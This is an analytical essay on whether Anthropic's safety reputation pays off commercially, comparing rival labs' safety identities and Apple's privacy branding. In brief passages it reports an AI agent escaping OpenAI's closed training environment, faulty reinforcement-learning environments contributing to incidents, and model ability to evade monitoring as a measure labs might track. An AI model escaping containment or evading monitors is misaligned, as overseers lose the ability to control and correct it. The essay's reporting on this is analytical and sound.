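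Scarcity also helped Anthropic sell its shares. It was the first major AI lab to list, so people who wanted to invest directly in a leading lab had few alternatives. Sam Altman, whose own company plans to go public in 2027, said that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply.

The analysts who explained their views mostly talked about business, and none cited safety as a reason to buy or avoid the shares. Peter Andersen, a fund manager, thought the shares had probably started out too expensive. Fiona Cincotta of the brokerage StoneX worried that slower construction of data centres could hold Anthropic back. The brokers Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush began coverage with positive views and price targets of up to $150. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, pointed to rapid revenue growth, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

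PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, gave Anthropic's governance 8.0 in a scorecard published before the S-1 became public. It noted the company's legal duty to balance its mission against shareholders' returns. But it expected the score to settle between 5.5 and 8.5 once the filing resolved questions about founder control and the Trust. The score could therefore fall by 2.5 points but rise by only 0.5, which suggests that PitchBook saw the structure mainly as a risk.

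Even a valuable safety brand would be hard to detect in the share price. If investors thought the brand was worth 5% of the company, that would have been about $88 billion at the first day's close, more than the offering raised. Yet the share price rose 15% on November 30 alone.

Public events involving safety don't give a clear answer either. The MisAnthropic Statement appeared the day before trading began, and the shares still closed 17% above the offering price. In late November, Amodei proposed new limits on AI development and said Anthropic would wait at least six weeks before starting to train its next model. The shares rose sharply around that time, even though investors who saw caution as a cost had a reason to sell. AiSeek lists other possible causes, including rumours that Anthropic's AI had found a way to break a new form of encryption, so some traders may have been buying because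 of a frightening capability.

Some of the demand for Anthropic's shares comes from funds that have to buy whatever an index contains, regardless of what their managers think of the company. The index company MSCI added the shares to its main global indexes at the end of November, and they could join the Nasdaq 100 on December 11. JPMorgan estimates that joining the Nasdaq 100 would lead to $12.7 billion of purchases, partly by such funds.

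## How rival labs use or reject a safety identity

Anthropic's competitors all publish safety policies, but most of them market themselves mainly on something else, such as wide access, a trusted company name or fewer restrictions. Their experience gives some idea of what a lab loses without a safety brand.

### OpenAI's early promises

OpenAI had a safety identity before Anthropic existed. In its 2018 charter, it worried that building very advanced AI could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI promised to stop competing and help if a careful project that shared its values came close to succeeding first. Under the charter, a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Keeping this promise would have been a greater sacrifice than the pause in Anthropic's old RSP, because OpenAI would have given up the race altogether.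 But the company left the details to case-by-case agreements, and it has never acted on the promise.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superhuman AI. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team within days. Leike complained that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left that spring because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly.

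OpenAI lost respected researchers in the departures, some of whom went to Anthropic, but it is hard to find customers who left. ChatGPT grew from about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 900 million in February 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $70 billion in November 2026, compared with $81 billion for Anthropic. OpenAI might have grown faster with its reputation intact, but its growth shows that a lab can become very large after a public quarrel with its safety staff.

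OpenAI makes a vaguer commitment in its current principles than it did in the charter. It expects that it will sometimes have to work with governments and other labs to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. It also reserves the right to change the principles and promises to be open about any changes.

### Safety through wide access

*Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) describes the identity OpenAI now prefers. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argue that the future is safer if many people hold power, so everyone should have as much AI as they need. On this view, a major danger is that a few companies or governments will control AI, and a cheap product with a huge audience is part of the remedy. OpenAI has turned its mass market into a safety argument, much as Anthropic turned its lack of advertising into a reason to trust Claude.

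The essay also includes the sentence "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want." The Decoder contrasts this with the previous autumn, when OpenAI aimed to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. By June 2026, OpenAI expected only that AI systems might be doing "a significant fraction" of its research by March 2028, alongside people. But the plan had changed less than the tone, since an automated AI researcher was still the first of the essay's three goals.

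OpenAI's political activity made some people doubt its policy proposals. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, told Fortune (2026) that a document OpenAI published in April was a real improvement, with good ideas on auditing and incident reporting. But he pointed out that OpenAI executives supported Leading the Future, the political network that wants light regulation.

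By September OpenAI was asking for much more. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported its appeal on September 9, a few days before Amodei published his own call for a slowdown. Altman and Pachocki had also proposed in June that an international body should be able to slow development, so OpenAI was not simply repeating Amodei's essay.

OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models that month, after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where the company was training it. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The pause is better evidence than an essay, but a company whose test environment has just failed has practical reasons to stop and repair it. OpenAI's first safety framework, published in December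 2023, had also included a conditional promise to stop, comparable to the one Anthropic withdrew in February. It allowed further development only of models whose risk was rated "high" or lower after safeguards.

### The proposal for agreed limits

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's internal measurements of perplexity and suggested that labs use it to agree on common limits. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight, as a geometric average, has a perplexity of 8, as though it were choosing between eight equally likely options. Labs measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the two rank models in the same order.

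Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, turned this into a broader proposal on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, but they also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

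Constantin points out that the proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it and what would happen to a lab that didn't. Without those details it binds nobody, including OpenAI. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* describes Altman taking staff through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will struggle to get every leading lab to accept one.

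However, publishing the measurements was a concession, which Pachocki acknowledged gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for publishing them anyway. He also quoted Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI in 2024 because he didn't trust it, as writing, "More than Anthropic did!"

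Anthropic replied on December 4. Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) identified three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

The main one is that loss misses whatever a model learns in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward it for solving problems or writing good code. Kaplan used OpenAI's own models as examples. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on his reply, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, give the scores on Anthropic's internal index of capability:

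| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower (better) than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model. Kaplan's second objection is that a lab could avoid the limit with almost no drawback by changing its training so that the loss looked worse without making the model weaker. The third is that labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

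Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. Among downloadable models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as at the frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the best models gained 10 points a year, models under a cap would therefore still gain about 5. A cap might slow progress less than this, because labs that couldn't improve pretraining would spend more on everything else. Closed models may also behave differently.

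Kaplan didn't reject limits, but he wanted labs to track loss along with a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The added measures would make limits harder to cheat but also harder to agree on, since each lab could dispute them. Any lab would also prefer a measure that restrains its rivals first, and outsiders can't tell which lab a measure would restrain first until somebody proposes a number.

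OpenAI published commercially sensitive data in the name of safety, and Anthropic published the equivalent twelve days later. The exchange is one of the better examples of a race to the top, with OpenAI leading. Anthropic was also acting on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the delay to Anthropic's next training run on the same day as Altman and Brockman's proposal.

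### Google and Microsoft

Google is already a large, well-known company, and it presents responsibility as one of its qualities. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project, it published AI principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed both promises in February 2025 and now groups its principles under innovation, responsible development and collaboration.

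That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini as its first model. Two months later Anthropic risked much of its business to keep its promises about weapons and surveillance on the same platform. Google had already dropped similar promises, with far less publicity, and gained a military customer. Some Google employees objected, but nothing suggests that many businesses stopped buying from Google as a result.

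Google also seems to have suffered little from lapses in disclosure. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro and published the usual safety documentation only weeks later, and 60 British legislators accused it of breaking an international commitment. A company known mainly for safety might have found this more embarrassing. Google does have a strong reason besides branding to be careful, because a serious AI failure could damage its much larger search and advertising business.

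Microsoft adopted a safety slogan late. Its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing human-level general AI on its own until the two companies revised the agreement in October 2025. The next month it formed a team under Mustafa Suleyman to build what he called "humanist superintelligence". Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* quotes him defining this as advanced AI built to "work for, in service of, people and humanity". The announcement came days after OpenAI had warned of catastrophic risks from superintelligence, and it let Microsoft present its new lab as different from OpenAI's.

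No published figure shows that the phrase won Microsoft any business. Large companies already preferred to buy AI from established suppliers, and many had used Microsoft's software for decades. Microsoft also builds its products with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a company that buys Copilot relies on those labs' safety practices as well as Suleyman's.

### A safety identity with nothing to sell

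Safe Superintelligence comes closest to testing a safety identity in isolation. Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded it in June 2024, a month after Sutskever left OpenAI. They announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and said this would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure.

Investors gave the company, which had around ten employees, $1 billion that September at a valuation of about $5 billion. In April 2025 it raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. It had no revenue, so investors can't have been paying for a successful coding tool. This seems like strong evidence that safety attracts capital.

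But investors were also paying for Sutskever, one of the best-known researchers in the field. A famous founder could raise billions without a safety identity. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in early 2025, and by July it had raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion without releasing a product. She promised AI that people could understand and adapt to their needs, and said much less about protection against catastrophe. The $20 billion difference between the two companies' valuations might reflect safety, but it might equally reflect Sutskever's scientific record.

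Meta's interest in Safe Superintelligence also suggests that the company's people were the main attraction. CNBC reported in June 2025 that Meta had tried to buy the company and that Sutskever had refused. Gross then left for Meta. Meta had one of the worst safety grades in the industry, so it was presumably not looking for a safety brand.

The founders' plan to avoid products has also become less firm. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now saw more value in releasing AI gradually, because people find it hard to imagine very powerful AI until they see it. If the company starts selling something, it will face the same commercial pressure as its competitors. Until then, its experience can show how much investors and recruits value a safety identity, but not how much customers do.

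### SpaceXAI and Meta

Elon Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade. He signed a public letter in 2023 asking for a six-month pause and supported California's SB 1047 when the larger labs opposed it. Yet he has marketed Grok as a chatbot that answers questions others refuse. In July 2025, Grok posted praise for Hitler on X. Less than a week later, his company, xAI, announced its share of the Pentagon contracts.

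The image scandal of January 2026 was a much harder test. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia, Malaysia and then the Philippines blocked Grok, but they restored access within weeks after the company promised safeguards.

The investigations could cost more than the bans did. California's attorney general ordered the company to stop producing the images. The European Commission opened a case against X under a law that allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, and Britain's Ofcom can fine companies up to 10%. In February French prosecutors searched X's offices in Paris as part of a wider criminal inquiry.

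Investors stayed with the company. On January 6 it announced $20 billion of new funding, above its target of $15 billion, although it must have negotiated most of the deal before the scandal. SpaceX's agreement in early February to buy the company at a valuation of $250 billion is better evidence, but SpaceX is also Musk's company, so the valuation wasn't an independent buyer's judgement.

Businesses don't seem to have avoided SpaceXAI either, given how fast its paid adoption rose later in the year. Kharazian writes that it became the fastest-growing software company in Ramp's data. He also reports that investors marked the company down after the Democrats' victory in November because of Musk's ties to the Trump administration, but he sees no evidence that business customers will leave over those ties. Ramp's records can't show how many consumers rejected Grok because of the images, or how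 many large companies ruled it out before a sale began.

Meta's identity has changed from openness to personal empowerment. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued that freely downloadable models were safer because many people could inspect them and no single company would control them. In July 2025 he promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone, and contrasted this with rivals who wanted to direct AI centrally and automate all valuable work. But he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

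Two weeks later Reuters published internal Meta rules that had allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta said the passages were a mistake and removed them, and a US senator opened an investigation. The company's revenue still grew 22% that year. Nearly all of that revenue came from advertising on social networks that people had already joined, so the growth is weak evidence of whether users trusted its AI.

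Meta may have had to pay more to recruit people because of its weak reputation for safety. Its enormous offers may have had to compete with Anthropic's mission, but also with better colleagues or faster-rising shares.

### The argument over human control

In November 2026 Anthropic's rivals presented themselves as more protective of people than Anthropic. Mills (2026) reported on November 25, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this was safe.

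Mills contrasted this with earlier statements by two rivals. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, had written that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman had said he wanted people to have "agency over the future". Neither man named Anthropic or was responding to the article. Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* shows Altman making the same argument at the start of the month.

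Mills also collected remarks by Amodei. In February he said society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and the same month he told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies used them first. In a 2024 essay he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources. But he also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

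Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted humans to surrender their free will. He argued that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). In *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei distinguishes letting AI govern, which he called "a terrible idea", from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, about which he has mixed views. He would accept limits on AI that builds more AI.

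This distinction covers most of Amodei's earlier remarks. A system that decides how to brake a car doesn't govern anyone, but an AI that distributes a society's resources comes much closer to governing. Amodei had described that as one possibility, not a plan. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply didn't address his earlier remarks.

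*Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes the CEO accusing rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they repeat slogans about human control without changing their products. Suleyman agreed with him about the slogans, though his own phrase "humanist superintelligence" could also be considered one.

OpenAI's documents lend the accusation some support, since the company opposed automating everything but made an automated AI researcher its first goal. But Anthropic's practice isn't obviously different. The Straits Times reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September and was speeding up work on its next model. OpenAI's pause that month was also more than a slogan, as an agreed limit would be if the labs ever adopted one.

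The dispute exposed a gap in Anthropic's brand, though there is no sign yet that customers cared. People who worry about AI may want a company to prevent disasters, but they may also want humans to keep making decisions that a machine could make better. A lab can be careful about disasters and still expect AI to take over many of those decisions.

### What rivals copied, and why

If Anthropic has set off a race to the top, rivals should adopt costly practices as well as similar language, and they should do so when nobody forces them to. Published safety frameworks are the oldest example:

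| Company | First safety framework | What governments were doing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Britain was asking labs to publish safety policies before its November summit |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | The British summit had just taken place |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | A summit in Seoul began days later |
| Meta, Microsoft and xAI (as a draft) | February 2025 | The deadline that companies had accepted in Seoul fell that month |

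OpenAI's speed fits Amodei's account that others followed Anthropic within months, but the timing of the later frameworks fits government pressure much better. Meta, Microsoft and xAI had promised in Seoul to publish a framework before the next summit, and all three did so in the final days before it. Now that California, New York and the EU have rules about such documents, a new framework shows only that a company is following the law or preparing to.

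Labs may have copied weaker commitments too. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Ten months later, Anthropic made its own promise to delay depend on competitors. Anthropic may have reached that position independently, but the order of events doesn't fit well with the theory that Anthropic leads and other labs become more careful.

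The best evidence of Anthropic's influence is that OpenAI also agreed to host outside evaluators. Amodei's September plan would give these evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops. Within days, Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that both Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to this. METR was already working inside Anthropic that autumn, and in mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. No law required either company to admit them, and the White House accord created an expectation of some outside evaluation, but not of evaluators working inside the companies.

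The language about human control probably has a different cause, which is fear of a public backlash against AI. Mills reports that some AI leaders were privately frustrated with talk of handing decisions to AI because they feared it would feed such a backlash. That same week Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, argued that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Voters across the country had just rejected data centres. Under those conditions, a company would want to sound protective of people even without Anthropic as a rival.

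Rival labs mostly don't pitch safety to customers, which suggests they aren't copying it as a way to win them. OpenAI's Super Bowl advertisement was about building things, and Google's was about moving house. When Anthropic's data-retention rule annoyed businesses, OpenAI offered them zero retention instead of a stricter safeguard. OpenAI does ask for shared standards on when development "should slow or stop", but in a text about government policy. The labs seem to think that safety persuades legislators, researchers and the general public more than it persuades customers.

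## Apple's privacy branding as a longer record

Apple has marketed itself on privacy since 2014, through lawsuits, fines and some awkward compromises. That makes it a useful comparison for Anthropic, because no AI lab has marketed itself as careful for long enough to show whether such a brand lasts.

### From an open letter to a prompt on every iPhone

In September 2014, shortly after hackers published intimate photos that celebrities had stored on Apple's iCloud, CEO Tim Cook posted an open letter about privacy. Rayman (2014) quotes his warning about free online services: "you're not the customer. You're the product". In the full letter, reprinted in MacDailyNews' *Apple CEO Tim Cook has posted an open letter on Apple.com* (2014), Cook also gave a business reason to believe him, which was that Apple sold "great products" and so had no need to build profiles of its users for advertisers.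 In Fortune's (2014) view, Edward Snowden's revelations about US surveillance had given Cook a way to attack Google.

The promise was tested in February 2016, when a court ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Apple would have had to write software that weakened the phone's security. Cook refused in a letter reprinted by MacDailyNews (2016), because he thought the government should not force a company to build a backdoor into its products. He also stressed to staff, in *Tim Cook Emails Apple Employees*, that Apple had helped the authorities after the attack. Amodei similarly listed Claude's military uses when he refused the Pentagon.

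The refusal was unpopular. In a Pew survey that month, 51% of Americans said Apple should unlock the phone and 38% said it should not, and Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, called for a boycott. The FBI dropped the case in March after an outside firm got into the phone. iPhone sales fell that year for the first time, but they had been unusually high in 2015, so the fall doesn't show that Apple lost customers because of the refusal.

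Apple began advertising privacy heavily in 2019. During a Las Vegas technology fair that January, it put up a huge billboard reading "What happens on your iPhone, stays on your iPhone". Its "Privacy. That's iPhone." campaign followed in March.

In April 2021, Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency (ATT). Until then, apps could read an advertising identifier on each iPhone by default. If someone saw an ad for shoes on Facebook and bought them in the shoe company's app, the company could send the identifier to Facebook's owner, Meta, which then knew that the ad had worked. Under ATT, an app has to ask permission first. *Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2024) cites early reports that 80–85% of people who saw the question refused. AppsFlyer, which measures advertising for app companies, put consent at 50% in 2025, so the refusal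 rate may have fallen.

### A promise that cost rivals more than Apple

About half of Apple's $416 billion revenue in its 2025 financial year came from iPhones. Meta depends on advertising instead, and it expected Apple's App Tracking Transparency (ATT) to cost it about $10 billion in 2022. *Revenue Attribution on iOS 14 using Conversion Values in F2P Games* (2021) quotes Snapchat's chief executive blaming Apple's changes for part of a missed revenue target.

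Advertisers also suffered. In the final version of their study, Aridor and colleagues (2025) found that clicks on the Meta ads most affected by ATT fell 37%. Online shops that relied heavily on Meta had 8–40% lower revenue than those that relied on it less, and most of the losses fell on small firms. Meta recovered, and its revenue grew 16% in 2023.

Sources disagree on whether Apple profited. *The PET Paradox* (2024) states that Apple's share of the advertising market tripled, and suggests this may be because Apple didn't count its own tracking across its apps as tracking and worded its own request for personalised ads more favourably. But an economist Apple paid to study the question called claims that billions of dollars had moved to Apple "speculative", according to MacRumors' *Apple-Commissioned Report Says App Tracking Transparency Hasn't Significantly Benefitted Company* (2022). The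 evidence that Google benefited is clearer. Aridor and colleagues estimated in their draft that Google gained about five percentage points of advertising spending, but they did not study Apple's own results, as UCLA Anderson Review's *Barred From Stalking Us Across the Internet, Returns for Some Advertisers Plummet* points out.

ATT also did little damage to Apple's app store. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2023) compared the store with Google's in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* and found that the number of apps soon recovered from an initial decline and that users' engagement and ratings did not change meaningfully.

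ATT is weak evidence that Apple would sacrifice much for privacy, since a company that cared only about profit might have introduced it too. But a company can more easily keep a promise that suits its business, which is also why Anthropic's promise to keep Claude free of advertising is credible.

### What people say and what they pay for

Most people say in surveys that they care about privacy, but in experiments they often give it up for very little. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) describes a study in which almost 90% of participants said they were highly concerned about privacy and almost 90% agreed to give their name and address for a loyalty card. In another study, shoppers chose between two otherwise identical stores, one of which asked for more sensitive information. They tended to buy from whichever was cheaper, and showed no preference when the prices were equal.

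People's willingness to pay for privacy depends greatly on how the choice is presented. Alessandro Acquisti and two colleagues gave shoppers either an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 card that let the researchers link purchases to the shopper's name, then offered to swap it for the other card. About half of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, but only about one in ten of those who started with the $12 card gave up $2 for anonymity. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the difference to people's tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains, which makes them value privacy more when they would be giving it up than when they would be buying it.

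Some people object on principle to paying for privacy. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) describes a US survey in which 69% agreed that privacy is a right and that it is wrong to ask people to pay for it.

Cofone's alternative explanation is that people can't judge the risk. To test this, Cofone let participants either commit in advance to a decision about their data or keep the freedom to change it. People who feared giving in to temptation should have wanted to commit, while people unsure about the risk should have wanted flexibility. More participants chose flexibility, which suggests that people who disclose data may still value privacy.

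Few people pay for privacy in experiments, yet many refused tracking on their iPhones, partly because Apple asked them directly and refusing was free and took one tap. Their refusals show that people will accept protection when it is free and easy, but not that they bought the phone to get it.

### Did privacy sell iPhones?

Privacy plays a small role in phone buyers' survey answers. The *Smartphone Brand Loyalty Survey 2026* (2026) by SellCell, a website that compares prices for used phones, asked more than 5,000 Americans about their next phone. CIRP, a market research firm, asked people why they had switched from Android to iPhone, and AppleMagazine lists their answers.

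| Group | Main reasons | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone owners who plan to stay (SellCell) | Prefer Apple 60.8%, invested in Apple's other products and services 17.4% | 3.1% cited trust, such as privacy or security |
| Android owners who plan to stay (SellCell) | Prefer their brand 58.0%, never had a problem 23.5% | 2.9% cited trust |
| People who switched from Android to iPhone (CIRP) | Problems with the old phone 53%, new features 26%, cost 15%, iMessage and FaceTime 6% | No separate category |

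After seven years of Apple's privacy advertising, iPhone owners in CIRP's survey were hardly more likely than Android owners to name trust as their reason for staying. The survey probably understates the advertising's effect, because each person seems to have given only one reason, and "prefer Apple" could include liking its privacy policies. The survey also weakens the comparison between choosing Claude and wanting blue message bubbles, since only 6% switched for iMessage or FaceTime.

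Android users seem to have become a smaller share of iPhone buyers since the campaign began, which suggests that it did not win many of them over. MacRumors' *Survey Explores Why People Switch Mobile Operating Systems* (2018) put their share at 15–20% the year before the campaign began, and MacRumors' *iPhone Loyalty Rate Climbs to 87% as Switching to Android Slows* (2026) put it at 12% in early 2026. The campaign may still have helped Apple keep existing customers.

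However, MetaFacts' *iPhone and Android switchers swayed by privacy, learning, and AI attitudes*, based on a 2024 survey of 12,032 adults in four countries, links switching to attitudes about privacy. But switchers may differ from other users in these attitudes without having switched because of them. iPhone owners also tend to be richer, as Axios' *The Privacy Divide* (2018) notes, so they can more easily afford a phone that is both more expensive and more private.

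### Where Apple's conduct didn't match its advertising

The largest gap between Apple's privacy branding and its conduct, and the most profitable, is its search deal with Google. Google pays Apple to be the default search engine in Safari, and court documents put the payment at $20 billion in 2022, about a sixth of Apple's operating profit that year. Apple earned far more from Google's advertising business than most advertising companies earn in total. Cook defended the deal by saying that Google had the best search engine and that Safari limited tracking. In September 2025 a US judge allowed the payments to continue but banned exclusive agreements, and both sides appealed.

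In 2018, Apple moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to a company owned by a provincial government and stored the encryption keys in China. Apple said it had to follow local law. Refusing could have endangered its business in a region that brought in $64 billion in the 2025 financial year. Apple could fight the FBI in court and in public, but it had no comparable way to resist the Chinese government, and it chose to stay in China.

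Apple's handling of recordings from Siri, its voice assistant, most directly contradicted its privacy advertising. In 2019 the Guardian reported that contractors listening to recordings to check Siri's responses had heard medical conversations and people having sex. Apple apologised and began asking permission to keep recordings. It later agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit over accidental recordings, without admitting wrongdoing.

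Apple also tried to add a safety measure that many of its customers regarded as a breach of privacy. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones would compare photos being uploaded to iCloud with digital fingerprints of known images of child abuse, and that staff would review an account after about 30 matches. Critics feared that governments would make Apple search for other material. Apple delayed the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022. Abuse victims and the state of West Virginia have since sued Apple for failing to detect such images. Anthropic had a similar problem when it wanted to store Fable users' data to detect attacks, and it also gave way to customers who wanted privacy.

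European competition authorities objected to ATT because Apple set stricter rules for other companies' apps than for its own. France fined Apple €150 million in March 2025, and Italy fined it €98.6 million that December. The two fines together equal about six hours of Apple's revenue. Apple had warned that it might have to withdraw ATT in Europe, according to MacRumors' *Apple Warns App Tracking Transparency Could Be Disabled in Europe* (2025), but in August 2026 it settled with Germany. It promised to use neutral wording in its consent prompts for seven years and to have an independent trustee check that it does. Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says* reported that the changes would apply in almost all EU countries.

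The dispute isn't over. German advertisers complained in ZAW's *Apple must amend ATTF rules found to be in breach* (2026) that the remedy was too weak. Holt (2026), in *Apple has been sued for $2.7 billion over App Tracking Transparency rules*, reported a class action in Britain. Poland's competition authority ordered changes in October, and Warsaw Business Journal's *UOKiK intervenes in Apple’s App Tracking Transparency policy* (2026) mentions that Apple will remove the word "tracking" from the question there. More people may agree to tracking once the question sounds less alarming, and ATT would then protect fewer people.

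None of these episodes caused a visible loss of iPhone customers. SellCell found that 96.4% of iPhone owners planned to stay with Apple in 2026, up from 91.9% in 2021. But people with years of photos and purchases in Apple's system can't leave as easily as a business can switch from Claude to another model, so Anthropic shouldn't expect its customers to be as patient.

### Privacy in Apple's AI

Apple makes the same privacy promise about AI. It runs many Apple Intelligence features on the phone itself and sends harder requests to its Private Cloud Compute servers, which Apple says delete the data after responding. Apple publishes the software for these servers so that researchers can inspect it, and an iPhone will not send a request to a server running unpublished software.

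Privacy didn't make up for weaker AI. Apple postponed the more capable Siri it had advertised in 2024, and in January 2026 it announced that its next models would be based on Google's Gemini. The models would still run on Apple's devices and Private Cloud Compute, so Apple kept its privacy promise but relied on an advertising company for the AI itself. Despite the delay, iPhone revenue reached a record $85 billion in the last quarter of 2025.

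### Where the comparison works

Apple's experience is most encouraging for the parts of AI safety that protect the customer. A hospital that uses Claude benefits directly if Anthropic keeps patient records secret, just as an iPhone owner benefits from an encrypted phone. Outsiders can also check some of these protections. Researchers can record what data an app sends, and *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) used this method to find that some apps were getting around ATT. A bank's engineers can similarly examine where an AI vendor stores the bank's data.

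Apple's record also gives a little support to the idea of a race to the top. After Apple introduced privacy labels and ATT, Google added labels to its own app store and announced a plan to limit tracking on Android. It kept the labels, which cost it little, but dropped much of the more ambitious tracking plan in 2025. Apple had more influence over app developers because it controlled the iPhone and could make them ask permission to track users. Anthropic has no such control over OpenAI or Google, and only a government could impose Anthropic's safety rules on them.

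### Where it fails

Protection against catastrophe mostly benefits people other than the buyer. Suppose a privacy feature costs $10 and is worth $15 to the buyer, who therefore gains $5. Now suppose that paying $10 more for a safer AI model prevents $100 of expected harm, spread evenly over 100 million people. Society gains $90, but the buyer's share of the benefit is a ten-thousandth of a cent. A selfish customer would buy the privacy feature and refuse the safer model, even with perfect information about both. Some customers will pay for other people's safety, as some pay for fair-trade coffee, but we can't tell how many from Apple's sales.

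If Cofone is right that people give up privacy because they can't judge the risk, they will find it much harder to judge the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. An iPhone owner can at least see the tracking prompt and decline, but a Claude subscriber can't see whether Anthropic's safeguards would stop a terrorist. If no attack happens, the subscriber still can't tell whether the safeguards worked or nobody tried. A trusted name could be worth more when buyers can't judge for themselves, but a company could also exploit that trust more easily.

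The two refusals differ in the same way. Apple was defending the security of its customers' phones when it resisted the FBI, whereas Anthropic's resistance to the Pentagon mainly protected people whom the military might watch or attack, most of whom had never paid for Claude.

Apple could also keep its privacy promise while improving the iPhone every year. Anthropic's most important safety commitment, the pledge to pause, could have required the company to stop improving its models. And Apple mostly offered to protect people from other companies' use of their data, whereas Anthropic warns about a danger it is helping to create.
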